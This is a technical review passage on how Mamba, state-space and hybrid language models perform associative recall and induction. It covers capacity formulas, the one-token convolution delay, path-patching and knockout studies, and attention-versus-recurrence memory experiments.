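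The table gives perfect recall, but it is far too big. A vocabulary of 1,024 symbols needs more than a million entries, and a list of 16 pairs would fill only 16 of them with associations needed for recall.

### Compressing the table

The model can save memory by replacing the one-hot vectors with shorter ones. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that many orthogonal vectors can fit into a much smaller space and stay nearly orthogonal, with the number of dimensions growing only with the logarithm of the number of vectors. In the compressed circuit, values have $D$ dimensions (the embedding size) and keys have $N$ (the state size), so the table shrinks to $D \times N$.

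"Nearly" is where the errors come from. Suppose that after compression, the key of C has an inner product of 0.3 with the key of A and −0.2 with the key of F. The query for C then returns

$$v_3 + 0.3\,v_2 - 0.2\,v_9$$

where $v_3$ is the compressed vector of 3. The model compares this mixture with the vector of each candidate. Suppose these also overlap a little, with inner products of 0.25 between 2 and 3, −0.1 between 3 and 9, and 0.4 between 2 and 9.

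| Candidate | From the pair C 3 | From the pair A 2 | From the pair F 9 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.075 | 0.02 | 1.095 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.47 |
| 9 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.20 | −0.18 |

The right answer still has the highest score, but 2 now has a sizeable one. Of that score, 0.25 comes from the overlap between the values 2 and 3, 0.30 from the overlap between the keys A and C, and −0.08 from the product of two overlaps, one between keys and one between values. Each such product is small, but every additional pair in the list adds another, so in a long list they become the main source of error.

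### The law for state size and embedding size

Random vectors in $D$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{D}$, and those in $N$ dimensions by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. A product of the two is therefore about $1/\sqrt{ND}$. The products are as often negative as positive, so with $N_f$ pairs, or facts, they partly cancel and add up to a typical error of

$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{N_f}{ND}}$$

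The right answer has a score of about 1 and must beat the largest error among all the other symbols. With a vocabulary of $V$ symbols, the largest error is about $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ times the typical one. Recall therefore works when $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ is less than 1, which means that state size times embedding size has to grow as

$$ND \;\propto\; N_f \log V$$

The product $ND$ must double if the number of facts $N_f$ doubles, or if the vocabulary grows from $V$ to $V^2$ symbols. To rule out errors even in the worst case, where the overlaps all add up, $ND$ would have to grow as the square of $N_f \log V$.

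No recurrent model can improve on the growth rate. The query may be any of the keys, so the state has to retain all the values, and $N_f$ values carry about $N_f \log_2 V$ bits. Jelassi and colleagues used the same kind of argument for copying.

Koren and colleagues also derived the probability of correct recall:

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the bracketed expression is zero. The extra $N$ under the first root accounts for the overlap between the right value and other values. This overlap is present even if the list has only one pair.

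### Sixteen facts and 1,024 symbols

For 1,024 symbols, $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ is about 3.72. With 16 facts and a state size of 16, the formula gives:

| Embedding size $D$ | First term | Minus 3.72 | Predicted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.83 | −0.89 | 19% |
| 32 | 4.00 | 0.28 | 61% |
| 64 | 5.66 | 1.93 | 97% |
| 128 | 8.00 | 4.28 | over 99.9% |

At $D = 64$, going from 16 to 32 facts lowers the prediction from 97% to 81%. Keeping 16 facts but expanding the vocabulary to 50,000 symbols lowers it only to 84%, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The 97% figure is slightly too low and should be closer to 99%, because the largest of about a thousand random errors is usually a little over 3 times the typical one.

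This kind of storage is also inefficient. In this task, half the vocabulary serves as keys and half as values, so each of the 16 values carries 9 bits and the list carries 144. The model with $D = 64$ uses $ND = 1{,}024$ numbers to recall the values fairly reliably, or about seven numbers per bit. A single number could in principle hold many bits, so although the storage grows at the best possible rate, it wastes most of the state.

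Even so, the waste is too small to explain the copying results. One layer of the Mamba that Jelassi and colleagues tested has 32,768 numbers in its state, counted the same way, or 23 for each bit in a 300-letter string. Copying isn't quite the same task, because its keys would be n-grams that share letters, but the model also has 23 other layers.

The model's state may start to run out of room on the longest strings that Trockman and colleagues used. If those strings came from a 26-letter alphabet, 4,000 letters carry about 19,000 bits, and the state in each of the model's two layers has about seven numbers per bit. The capacity limit might not be far beyond that length.

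### Does the formula predict what trained models do?

Koren and colleagues trained simplified models with many combinations of $D$ and $N$, including 1,024 symbols and 16 facts. When they plotted accuracy against the first term of the formula, the points fell close to the predicted curve. They kept the best of several training runs for each combination, which is the right choice for measuring capacity, but a typical run may do worse.

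The formula fit less well at larger scale. With vocabularies of 1,000 to 50,000 symbols and up to 1,000 facts, accuracy fell faster than predicted as the vocabulary grew: the slopes were 1.18 to 1.56 instead of 1. Koren and colleagues attribute the difference to approximations in the theory.

In models with several layers, accuracy depended on the state size multiplied by the number of layers. One layer with a state size of 12, two layers of 6 and four layers of 3 all reached about 38%. Adding heads improved recall only when each head had its own keys and queries, which requires more parameters. Mamba-2 normally shares its keys and queries across heads, and this gives no more capacity than a single head.

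### Reading the table out of a trained model

A good fit to the curve doesn't prove that the models use this circuit, so Koren and colleagues also examined the weights. Training can rotate the vectors in one matrix and undo the rotation in the next, so a model can compute the same thing as their construction with weight matrices that look completely different. They therefore examined products of the matrices, which such rotations don't affect. These products, the matrices $G_{kq}$ and $G_{vv}$ described earlier, have the pattern that the circuit requires.

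They used the same idea to invert the hidden state. The raw state of a trained model looks like random numbers. Multiplying it on one side by the weights that turn a symbol into a query, and on the other by the weights that turn the result into an answer, expands it into a table with a row and a column for every symbol. The large entries in this table marked the pairs in the input, much as in the small table for A, C and F.

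The expanded table is a vivid demonstration but only limited evidence, because each column is the answer the model would give if that symbol were the query. Any simplified model that answers correctly must therefore produce a table with its largest entries in the right places. The inversion adds a view of all the pairs in one state at once, including pairs that are never queried. The products of the weights are better evidence of how the pairs were stored.

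To find which parts of Mamba are necessary for recall, the researchers simplified a one-layer model in steps, retraining it each time. Accuracy stayed at 100% as they removed the decay, the gate and the nonlinearity after the convolution, then cut the filter from four tokens to two. With a one-token filter, the state still held the values but no longer linked them to their keys, and accuracy fell to 6%, the rate expected from choosing at random among the 16 values in the list.

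### Where full Mamba departs from the theory

The formula describes the simplified model. Full Mamba, with its gates, decay and nonlinear parts, follows a curve of the same shape but is more accurate. For multi-query recall, the theory replaces $N_f$ in the formula with $\tfrac{5}{4}N_f$, because some of the random filler between queries also looks like new pairs. The full model fits the curve with $\tfrac{5}{8}N_f$ instead, as though it had half as many facts to store. With 16 facts, 1,024 symbols, $N = 16$ and $D = 32$, this change raises the predicted accuracy from 52% to 76%.

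Koren and colleagues chose the factor of one half to fit the results, and the theory doesn't explain it. The extra parts might keep some of the filler out of the state or reduce the errors at read-out. A similar curve also doesn't show that full Mamba uses the same circuit, since any method that stores pairs in a table of this size would make much the same errors. Arora and colleagues got more direct evidence from interventions, finding that full Mamba usually joins the key and value one position later.

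A more basic weakness of the simplified circuit is that it can't replace the value stored under a repeated key. Suppose the list contains C 3 and later C 9, and the model has to give the latest value. The state adds both values to the same column, so the query returns an even mixture. When each key occurred $N_k$ times, a single layer was right about one time in $N_k$, which is what random guessing among the values stored for that key would achieve. Two layers solved the problem. The first reads out the value already stored under C, and the second writes the difference between the new value and the old one, which leaves only the new value. The delta rule does the same in a single layer.

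An induction head that matched only on content would have the same trouble with two earlier Cs, but one that also used position could give more weight to the more recent C. The simplified Mamba has no comparable way to weight recent pairs more heavily because it has no decay. Full Mamba has decay, but fading old values stored under C would tend to fade other old pairs too.

Pretrained models show the same general trend as the theory. Koren and colleagues gave Mamba-2 language models of 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters lists of pairs such as "bxwgemhg=64304", followed by one of the keys. Accuracy fell as the lists grew longer. The largest model did best, but the smaller ones did not rank in order of size. An eight-letter random key normally takes up several tokens, so a filter that joins only neighbouring tokens can't link the whole key to its number in one step.

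## Pretrained Mamba language models

Mamba models trained on ordinary text can recall key-value pairs from a list, though they get worse as the list grows. Accuracy alone doesn't show how they do it. In most small Mambas that learned associative recall, the short convolution joined a key to its value one token after the value, and the recurrent state kept the pair until the key returned. If pretrained models work the same way, changing the convolution's output at that position alone should change the answer.

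### The name that occurs only once

In the text "Then Anna, Ben and Clara went to the park. Clara and Anna gave a book to", the natural next word is "Ben", the only one of the three who isn't giving the book. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), because the model has to predict the name of the person who receives the object. The model has to carry names across many tokens, detect which ones recur, and copy the one that doesn't. Plain induction would not solve the task, since looking up what followed "Anna" or "Clara" the first time doesn't lead to Ben.

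Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters, which gets about 96% of such sentences right. To find which layers move the relevant information between tokens, they first replaced the input to every layer's convolution with its value from a prompt in which one name was different and the answer changed, so that whatever the layers passed between tokens came from the wrong prompt. They then restored the layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%.

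Layer 39 always came first, and layer 15 was also in every final set. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, even though removing it ruined performance, so it probably mostly processes each token separately. Layer 39 also passes its result almost entirely to the last token of the prompt. In a reduced version of the model that could still do the task, cutting layer 39's connections from all other positions lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

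Information about each name entered layer 39's state one token late, at the comma or word after the name. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have moved it there. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso separately corrupted the convolution's inputs from the current token and from each earlier one. Only the input from one token back mattered, so layer 39 does the shifting itself.

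They also noticed that the weights for three steps back were all zero, probably because of a bug in the code used to train Mamba. This model's four-token filter therefore covers only three tokens. That is still just enough for the mechanism in the toy models, which takes the value from one step back and the key from two steps back.

To test how layer 39 represents names, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the input to its recurrence at the token after each name, separately for every name and every place in the sentence. They could then subtract the average for one name and add the average for another:

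$$\tilde{x} = x - \bar{x}_{\text{Ben}} + \bar{x}_{\text{Dan}}$$

After this edit, the model ranked the inserted name above the original more than 95% of the time. Overwriting the whole vector with the new name's average worked less well. The success of addition is good evidence that the name occupies a separable, linear part of the vector. The state presumably holds the name in the same form, because the recurrence adds its input to the state, but the edit changed only the input. The edit also left the vector at the name's own position unchanged, so that position can't have been supplying much information about the name.

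Averaged vectors were interchangeable among the first three names in the prompt, so a vector for "Anna" as the first name also worked in the third position. They worked much less well for the fourth and fifth names, which are repeats. The convolution covers too few tokens to recognise a repeat, so some earlier layer must have compared the names and marked the later ones, and layer 15 is an obvious place to look. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso explain how names enter the state, but they left this comparison, the part of the task most like the matching step of induction, for future work.

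### An induction circuit with the same delay

In a more direct test using repeated random tokens, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, gave a 24-layer, 130-million-parameter Mamba inputs of the form A B … A, with 8 to 128 tokens between the two As. They used path patching, a kind of interchange intervention in which the replaced activation can affect the output only along chosen routes. They took the replacement activation from a run on the same input with a different token in place of B.

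They first replaced each layer's recurrent state just before the second A. Replacing layer 17's state had by far the largest effect. They then replaced the output of layer 17's convolution at one position at a time. The table gives the average change in B's logit, its score before the softmax.

| Distance between the two As | State of layer 17 replaced | Convolution output replaced at B | Convolution output replaced one token after B |
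|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −9.65 | 0.00 | −9.69 |
| 16 | −8.09 | −0.01 | −11.25 |
| 32 | −8.73 | −0.01 | −16.84 |
| 64 | −10.16 | 0.00 | −10.64 |
| 128 | −8.44 | −0.01 | −9.13 |

A drop of 8 in B's score would divide the odds of B by about 3,000 if all other scores stayed the same. The effect is nearly as large at 128 tokens as at 8 tokens, so the state holds the association with little decay over that range. B's own position contributes nothing. The association enters the state one token later, as it does in most of the toy models that Arora and colleagues examined.

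The last step was to replace the inputs to that convolution. Replacing the input at B's position lowered the logit by 9 to 15 when B was the corrupted token, but changed it by at most 1.5 when A was. When A was corrupted, replacing the input at A's position lowered the logit by 8 to 11. Earlier layers had therefore moved very little information about A to B's position, and layer 17's convolution combined the two tokens. This argues against the two-layer version of the mechanism, which small Mambas without a convolution learned on a different task.

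Corrupting the first A also tests the lookup. B is still in the input, but layer 17 now stores it under the wrong key, so the second A no longer retrieves it. A mechanism that simply boosted any recent token would still have boosted B.

Wang and colleagues describe layer 20 as having a weaker effect and the other layers as mostly irrelevant. This fits the results at short distances, where replacing layer 20's state lowered the logit by up to 2. At 64 and 128 tokens, however, replacing layer 12's state lowered the logit by about 2, a larger effect than layer 20's. Layer 12's effect was smaller at shorter distances and changed sign, so its effect at longer distances may be noise (each condition used 128 inputs), or a second route may partly take over at those distances.

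They conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, apart from what they call the "off-by-one" pattern. They found this pattern again in the same small model on the IOI task, where information about each name entered the state at the next token. As with the toy models, the conclusion that the algorithm is the same is reasonable for the flow of information but not for the components.

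The reported numbers show that B loses, but not which token gains. A stricter test would swap the keys of two stored pairs, with a few extra tokens before the query. Replacing layer 17's convolution output one token after each value should then switch the answer from one value to the other. That result would rule out the possibility that the replacements mainly damage the state.

Nobody has a tested explanation for the delay; Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave the question open, as do Wang and colleagues. One possibility is that each vector the convolution outputs has to provide a key, a value and a query at the same time. A one-token delay lets the model take these from three different tokens, as in the toy models. Writing at B would force the value and the query to come from the same token, which might make them harder to separate. Training models with filters of different widths could test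 this, because a two-token filter is too narrow for the delay.

### Features that respond to the same text

Wang and colleagues also compared what the two architectures represent. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, on every layer of their Mamba and of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Each dictionary had 24,576 features. They recorded how strongly each feature responded to a million tokens, and for each Pythia feature $i$ they looked for the Mamba feature with the most similar responses:

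$$\rho_i = \max_j \ \text{corr}(v_i, u_j)$$

Here $v_i$ and $u_j$ are the two features' responses over the million tokens. This maximum averaged 0.74, which is hard to interpret without a comparison, so they repeated the search under two easier conditions.

| Pythia features matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba features | 0.74 |
| Features of a second Pythia, trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
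| Features of a second set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

On this measure, changing the architecture reduces similarity barely more than changing the random seed. Matching individual neurons instead of features gave almost no similarity. However, the comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has twice as many layers as Pythia, so the search had twice as many features to choose from and was more likely to find a close match.

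The highest correlations also belonged mostly to simple features, such as one that responds to a single punctuation mark, while features with more complex meanings typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Any two models with the same tokenizer are likely to share the simple features. Subtracting each feature's correlation in the two-Pythia comparison helps to correct for this, and more than 60% of the features then showed almost no difference between architectures.

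Similarity scores are limited as evidence about induction mainly because two features can respond to the same tokens but be computed differently. A feature for "this token has occurred before" could look identical in two models, even if one computed it with attention and the other with a recurrence. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and GPT-2 but a functional similarity of only 0.23. The two models were trained on different text, so architecture may not explain the whole gap. The path-patching results are much better evidence about the mechanism than either set of similarity scores.

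### Attention tools without attention

Researchers who study transformers often block attention from one token to another and see whether the answer changes. Two studies of factual recall adapted this method to Mamba. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, cut off a token's contribution to all later tokens at once. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, intervened more selectively by zeroing chosen coefficients $\alpha_{t,s}$ of the unrolled recurrence, the counterparts of attention weights, across nine neighbouring layers.

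The one-token delay complicates this method. Blocking the subject in "Beats Music is owned by" means zeroing the coefficients for "Beats" and "Music", but these coefficients apply to inputs that the convolution has already mixed. If the convolution passes information about "Music" on to "is", blocking the subject leaves that information in place, and blocking "is owned by" removes it.

This might help explain one difference that Endy and colleagues found. In the Mamba models, the answer depended on the words after the subject in later layers, whereas in GPT-2 it depended on them mainly in early layers. They attribute such differences to the state-space layers. Blocking only the token after the subject would show how much of the effect comes from the convolution instead. An induction score based on $\alpha_{t,s}$ would also need to correct for the convolution. In the small Mamba that Wang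 and colleagues studied, the score at the second A should use the coefficient for the token after B. The standard transformer score would use the coefficient for B, which is one position too early.

Unlike attention knockout, the adapted method can block a token's contribution in selected channels. Endy and colleagues compared the slowest-decaying third of the channels with the fastest-decaying third. Blocking the subject's contribution only in the slow channels had nearly the same effect as blocking it in every channel, while blocking it only in the fast channels had almost no effect. If induction over 128 tokens uses the same state, it should depend on slow channels too.

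### Removing heads and removing channels

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, compared knockouts across architectures. Each prompt repeated one random token many times, with different random tokens in between, and ended with the repeated token. They measured serial recall, the probability of each token that had followed the repeated one earlier. Four transformers and three recurrent models all gave these tokens extra probability. One of the recurrent models, RecurrentGemma, also has attention layers that cover a stretch of recent text, so its result isn't clear evidence of recall without attention.

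In the transformers, they removed up to 100 heads with the highest induction scores. This lowered the successors' average probability more than removing random heads did in 13 of 16 comparisons. The recurrent models have no induction scores, so the researchers ranked channels, here the individual dimensions of a layer's output, by

$$s_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|u_c \,\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial u_c}\right|\right]$$

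where $u_c$ is the channel's value and $y$ is the correct successor. They then set the top channels to zero. In the table, a negative loss means that recall improved.

| Model | Channels removed | Loss of recall, top-ranked channels | Loss of recall, random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1% | 68% | −92% |
| Mamba | 5% | 98% | 6% |
| Mamba | 10% | 94% | 58% |
| Falcon-Mamba | 1% | 11% | 36% |
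| Falcon-Mamba | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Falcon-Mamba | 10% | 90% | 39% |
| RecurrentGemma | 1% | −17% | 10% |
| RecurrentGemma | 5% | 68% | 43% |
| RecurrentGemma | 10% | 97% | 59% |

The 5% rows for Mamba and Falcon-Mamba are the most convincing, because removing the chosen channels has a very large effect and removing random ones has almost none. At 10%, removing random channels does so much damage that the comparison is less informative. The random control is also unstable at 1%, where removing a few random channels from Mamba nearly doubled its recall. Averaging over many random selections would make it clearer what counts as a large effect.

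Bajaj and colleagues call the losses in the two kinds of model analogous. The losses are hard to compare because the results for transformers are absolute drops in probability, while those for recurrent models are percentages. In the plots for Llama, the average successor has a probability of about 0.0008 before any removal. Removing the top 100 heads, about a tenth of the total, lowered that by 0.00022, or roughly a quarter. Removing a tenth of Mamba's channels caused a 94% drop. Removing 100 random heads from Llama had almost no effect, whereas removing a random tenth of Mamba's channels caused a 58% drop. Both architectures lose recall, but the damage is far larger and less specific in Mamba.

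The bigger problem is how the researchers chose the parts to remove. An induction score is based on attention alone, so a knockout can disprove its prediction that a head matters for recall. The channel score instead multiplies a channel's value by the gradient, which gives a first-order estimate of how much the correct answer's log-probability would change if the channel were zero. The knockout then sets the channel to zero and measures the correct answer's probability, so a large loss mostly confirms that the estimate was accurate. Any model that can do the task, by whatever method, should have channels that pass this test.

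A channel also differs from a head in what its removal does. A head has its own queries and keys, so removing it takes away one complete matching and copying operation. In Mamba, all the channels in a layer share the vectors that do the matching. Removing some channels deletes part of what the layer retrieves, or part of what later layers need to read it, but leaves the matching in place. Bajaj and colleagues explicitly don't claim a one-to-one equivalence between heads and channels. Their knockouts show that recall in these models depends on a small share of the channels, which is equally compatible with an induction mechanism and with a model that finds the successors some other way.

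Choosing channels by a property that doesn't involve the answer, such as the decay rates that Endy and colleagues used, would make the comparison fairer. Another option is to find the channels in which the convolution carries tokens from one and two steps back, remove only those contributions, and check that the model still predicts ordinary text well. If recall collapsed but ordinary prediction didn't, the knockout would be evidence about how the model recalls.

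In a second experiment, Bajaj and colleagues gave the models five different triples with the same middle token, such as B A H and X A M, and ended the prompt with the first two tokens of one triple. The middle token alone was ambiguous, so the models had to use both tokens to choose the right continuation. Most models managed this, but Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, especially when the correct triple was the last one.

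The convolution's width may be part of the reason. If a layer stores M one token late, X is by then three steps back. In the model that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied, the weights for three steps back are zero. If the same is true of these models, no layer can store M under both X and A in one step unless an earlier layer has already combined X with A. Top-ranked channels mattered here too. Removing 5% of them reduced Mamba's performance by 64%, compared with 27% for random channels.

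### Similar states at repeated positions

Mohan and colleagues looked for induction in Mamba with the model intact. They gave it repeated sequences and computed the cosine similarity between its recurrent states at matching positions in the two copies. They took the high similarity as a sign that Mamba recognises the repeat.

But states at matching positions become similar even in a model that can't recall anything. Let $h_i$ be the state after $i$ tokens of the first copy and $h'_i$ the state after $i$ tokens of the second. In the first layer, once the convolution has moved past the start of each copy, both states receive exactly the same inputs and decay at the same rates. For a single channel,

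$$h'_i - h_i = (a_1 a_2 \cdots a_i)\,(h'_0 - h_0)$$

where $i$ counts from that point. With every decay factor at 0.9, only 12% of the original difference remains after 20 tokens. An untrained model would show the same convergence. Deeper layers can be more complicated, because their inputs depend on the earlier context, but they also receive much of the same information at both positions.

The similarity score also measures the wrong property, because induction depends on a difference between the states at a token's first and second appearance. In A 2 C 3 F 9 C, the state can't yet contain the link from C to 3 at the first C, but it must contain that link at the second C for the model to answer. A model that forgot the pair immediately could therefore score higher than one that remembered it. Knockouts test whether changing the model impairs recall, so even the imperfect channel removals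 by Bajaj and colleagues are stronger evidence.

Mohan and colleagues also conclude that Mamba needs a longer context than a transformer before induction emerges. Their evidence is partly that the size of Mamba's state grows as the sequence repeats, although a state that accumulates tokens can grow for many reasons. However, Wang and colleagues found a strong effect in a Mamba of the same size after a single occurrence of the pair, with the two As only eight tokens apart. Removing the contributions from one and two steps back in layer 17's convolution would directly test whether the similarity score measures induction. If the model then stopped recalling pairs while its states remained just as similar, the score would not be measuring induction.

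## Hybrid models that mix attention with recurrence

Hybrid language models typically use a few attention layers for exact recall and Mamba-2 or similar recurrent layers for the rest of the network to save memory. Both kinds of layer can in principle look up a stored pair, so researchers can study a trained hybrid to see which layers learned to perform recall.

### Gather heads and aggregate heads

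The most detailed account of recall in these models, *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025), starts with an ordinary transformer, Llama-3.1-8B. It examines how the transformer answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. One question asks for the central node of a wireless network and offers A. WPA, B. Access Point, C. WAP and D. Access Port. The model has to answer with a letter, so it must both know the answer and find the letter next to it.

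Two attention heads are central to this. The gather head (layer 16, head 22) attends from the line break token that ends each option to the option itself and copies information about it to the line break. The second line break then holds a summary of "B. Access Point". The aggregate head (layer 17, head 24) attends from the end of the prompt to the four line breaks, gives the most weight to the second, and passes on its summary, which contains the letter B.

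The same heads help Llama look up a number in a list with one word-number pair per line, such as "scallops:84". The gather head combines each word and its number at the line break, and the aggregate head finds the line whose word appears in the question.

| | Induction circuit | Gather and aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| What the first head copies | one token, to the next position | a whole segment, to its last token |
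| How it selects | by position | within the segment's boundaries |
| What the second head looks for | a mark that matches the current token | a summary that fits the question |
| What it copies | the token at the marked position | a letter or value that the first head put there |

A line break contains no answer, so the gather head has to supply both members of the pair, whereas a previous-token head only has to supply the first. Small Mambas also tend to join a pair one token after the value, so this timing is not unique to recurrent models.

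The matching step differs more. In the list, the aggregate head can match a repeated word, as an induction head does. In the wireless question, the right option need not repeat anything, so other parts of the model must have worked out that it answers the question. Gather-and-aggregate is therefore broader than induction, and lists with random pairings are the better test of whether a model uses it for induction.

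### How much depends on a single head?

To isolate the gather head and the aggregate head, Bick and colleagues removed Llama's layers one by one from the end. Accuracy on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, held up until they reached layer 17, and then fell sharply. They therefore kept layers 0 to 17 and removed every head in layers 16 and 17 except these two. They made similar cuts in two models without attention, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B (a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama).

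| Pruned model | Both kinds of head kept | Gather heads removed | Aggregate heads removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

Removing either head from the pruned Llama reduces it to guessing, while its score on tests of factual and commonsense knowledge stays at 39%. However, the pruned model has no other heads in those two layers that could take over. The same removals did less damage in the complete Llama, where accuracy on lists of 20 pairs fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

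The pruned recurrent models also depend on both kinds of head. In Falcon-Mamba, a "head" is a single channel, and the table's results for it involve four gather channels and four aggregate channels out of thousands. Bick and colleagues then restricted the remaining heads so that gather heads could combine only tokens from the same option and aggregate heads could use only the options' final tokens. Accuracy stayed the same in all three models, which is good evidence that information can take this route. The boundaries are probably less exact in the Mamba models because of the short convolution.

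Of the two recurrent models, Falcon-Mamba is the stronger evidence that the mechanism arises without attention. Llamba learned from Llama and has its heads in the same two layers, so it may have inherited the arrangement. Falcon-Mamba is not a copy of Llama, and its heads are in layers 35 and 36 of 64.

### Why the recurrent version works less well

In recurrent models, gather heads pick up information from outside the option, and aggregate heads give weight to tokens near the line breaks as well as to the line breaks. The pruned Llama needed only one aggregate head to keep 98% of its MMLU score, while the pruned Llamba needed two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four channels to reach 86%.

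Bick and colleagues attribute the weaker heads to the fixed size of the state. That may matter for long lists, but probably not for four short options. In a related argument, *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) attributes Mamba's failures on query-first prompts to timing, because the responsible component may not have the information it needs when it acts.

Recall also seems to be spread across more heads in recurrent models. Disabling the 30 heads most important for looking up list entries lowered the MMLU score of the complete Llama-3.1-8B from 68.1% to 38.7%, but that of Llamba-8B only from 60.7% to 58.1%. Bick and colleagues conclude that Llamba uses many weak heads with overlapping functions.

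Another possible reason is that the ranking works poorly in Llamba. Heads were ranked by removing them one at a time and testing the model on 1,000 lists. Removing any one head ranked 11th to 50th in Llamba left accuracy between 49.0% and 51.1%, a range little wider than the standard error of 1.6 points. Many of the 30 heads may therefore have contributed little.

### Putting attention back

Bick and colleagues also tested how much a recurrent model gains from a little attention. They built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama. It scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%.

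They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time, without further training. Most replacements made no difference or made the model worse, but restoring layer 17 raised MMLU accuracy to 50%. Restoring only that layer's main aggregate head raised accuracy to 44%, and adding a second one brought it to 50%, so two heads accounted for the layer's whole gain.

Recurrent heads may still be able to do what the restored attention heads did. The finished Llamba-8B, whose layers were trained together as well as separately, reached 60.7% on MMLU without attention. The restored heads probably repaired some damage from training the layers separately, and further training of the recurrent model repaired more of it.

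In Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, the aggregate step depends heavily on attention. Disabling nine attention heads at the last token, while leaving every recurrent layer intact, reduced MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9%, but scores on the knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. The recurrent layers couldn't make up for the loss, although they may have helped prepare the information those heads retrieved.

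### RecurrentGemma and Jamba without attention

Zani, Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, tested retrieval in RecurrentGemma-2B, a hybrid with ten heads in each attention layer. The model had to find one relevant statement, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text. With every attention head disabled, it never succeeded, though its general text quality declined only modestly. With two of the ten heads kept, it retained nearly all of its retrieval ability.

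In a follow-up, Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, found the same complete failure in RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. They gave the models the text and question twice, a method that can help recurrent models, but this did not restore retrieval. To find how few heads suffice, they kept only the heads whose attention was most concentrated. The number needed varied:

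| Model | Heads per attention layer | Where retrieval broke down |
|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 10 | 1 head left |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 16 | 2 heads left |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 32 | 4 to 6 heads left |

The range for Jamba reflects an inconsistency in the paper. One passage puts the collapse at six heads and another at four, while elsewhere the paper describes five as enough for near-perfect retrieval. Jamba lost about six points on MMLU with five heads per layer and 42 with none. The method reselects heads as the model runs, so the five heads may differ each time.

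Michalak and Abreu conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but the removal experiments can't show this. If the recurrent layers marked the tokens and attention matched them, removing attention would also reduce retrieval to zero.

One of their experiments suggests such a division of labour. They switched off RecurrentGemma-2B's attention while it processed the prompt, then switched it back on for the answer. Accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 50.3% for the unmodified model. Attention couldn't move information between the prompt's tokens in that run, so if the later lookup relied on marks, the recurrent layers must have written them. This is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, where removing a few heads during both stages cut accuracy to about 20%. The experiment would be worth repeating with random pairs, where a lookup needs the marks.

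### Exchanging one memory for another

A hybrid has two memories of the text it has processed: the attention cache, which holds the key and value vectors from its attention layers, and the state of its recurrent layers. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested these separately in Qwen3.5-4B, which uses Gated DeltaNet (the delta rule with decay), and Falcon-H1-3B, which uses Mamba. After the models processed a list, the researchers deleted one memory and then asked about an item.

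The models kept 64 to 98% of their normal accuracy with only the attention cache, but their accuracy fell to zero with only the recurrent state, even for very short lists. But when the text told the models to answer in a certain language, they kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy with only the recurrent state and about 1% with only the cache. With only the cache, a model could still name the requested language when asked, but it answered in English.

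Because the deletion itself might cause some of the failures, Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the models answered with the value from the first text in the language requested by the second. This is strong evidence that they rely on the cache for the value and the recurrent state for the language, but the recurrent state might still contain associations that the models don't use when the cache is available.

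Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found that some hybrids do use such associations. Their questions require two lookups. In one prompt, a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the office, and the question is where the ball is. In a second prompt, Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen, with Bob's location listed where Alice's was in the first prompt. Kale and colleagues copied the final token's vector from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. If the vector already holds the answer, the second run should favour "office". If it holds the name Alice, the second run should look up her location and favour "garden". If it holds only a position in the list, the second run should favour "kitchen".

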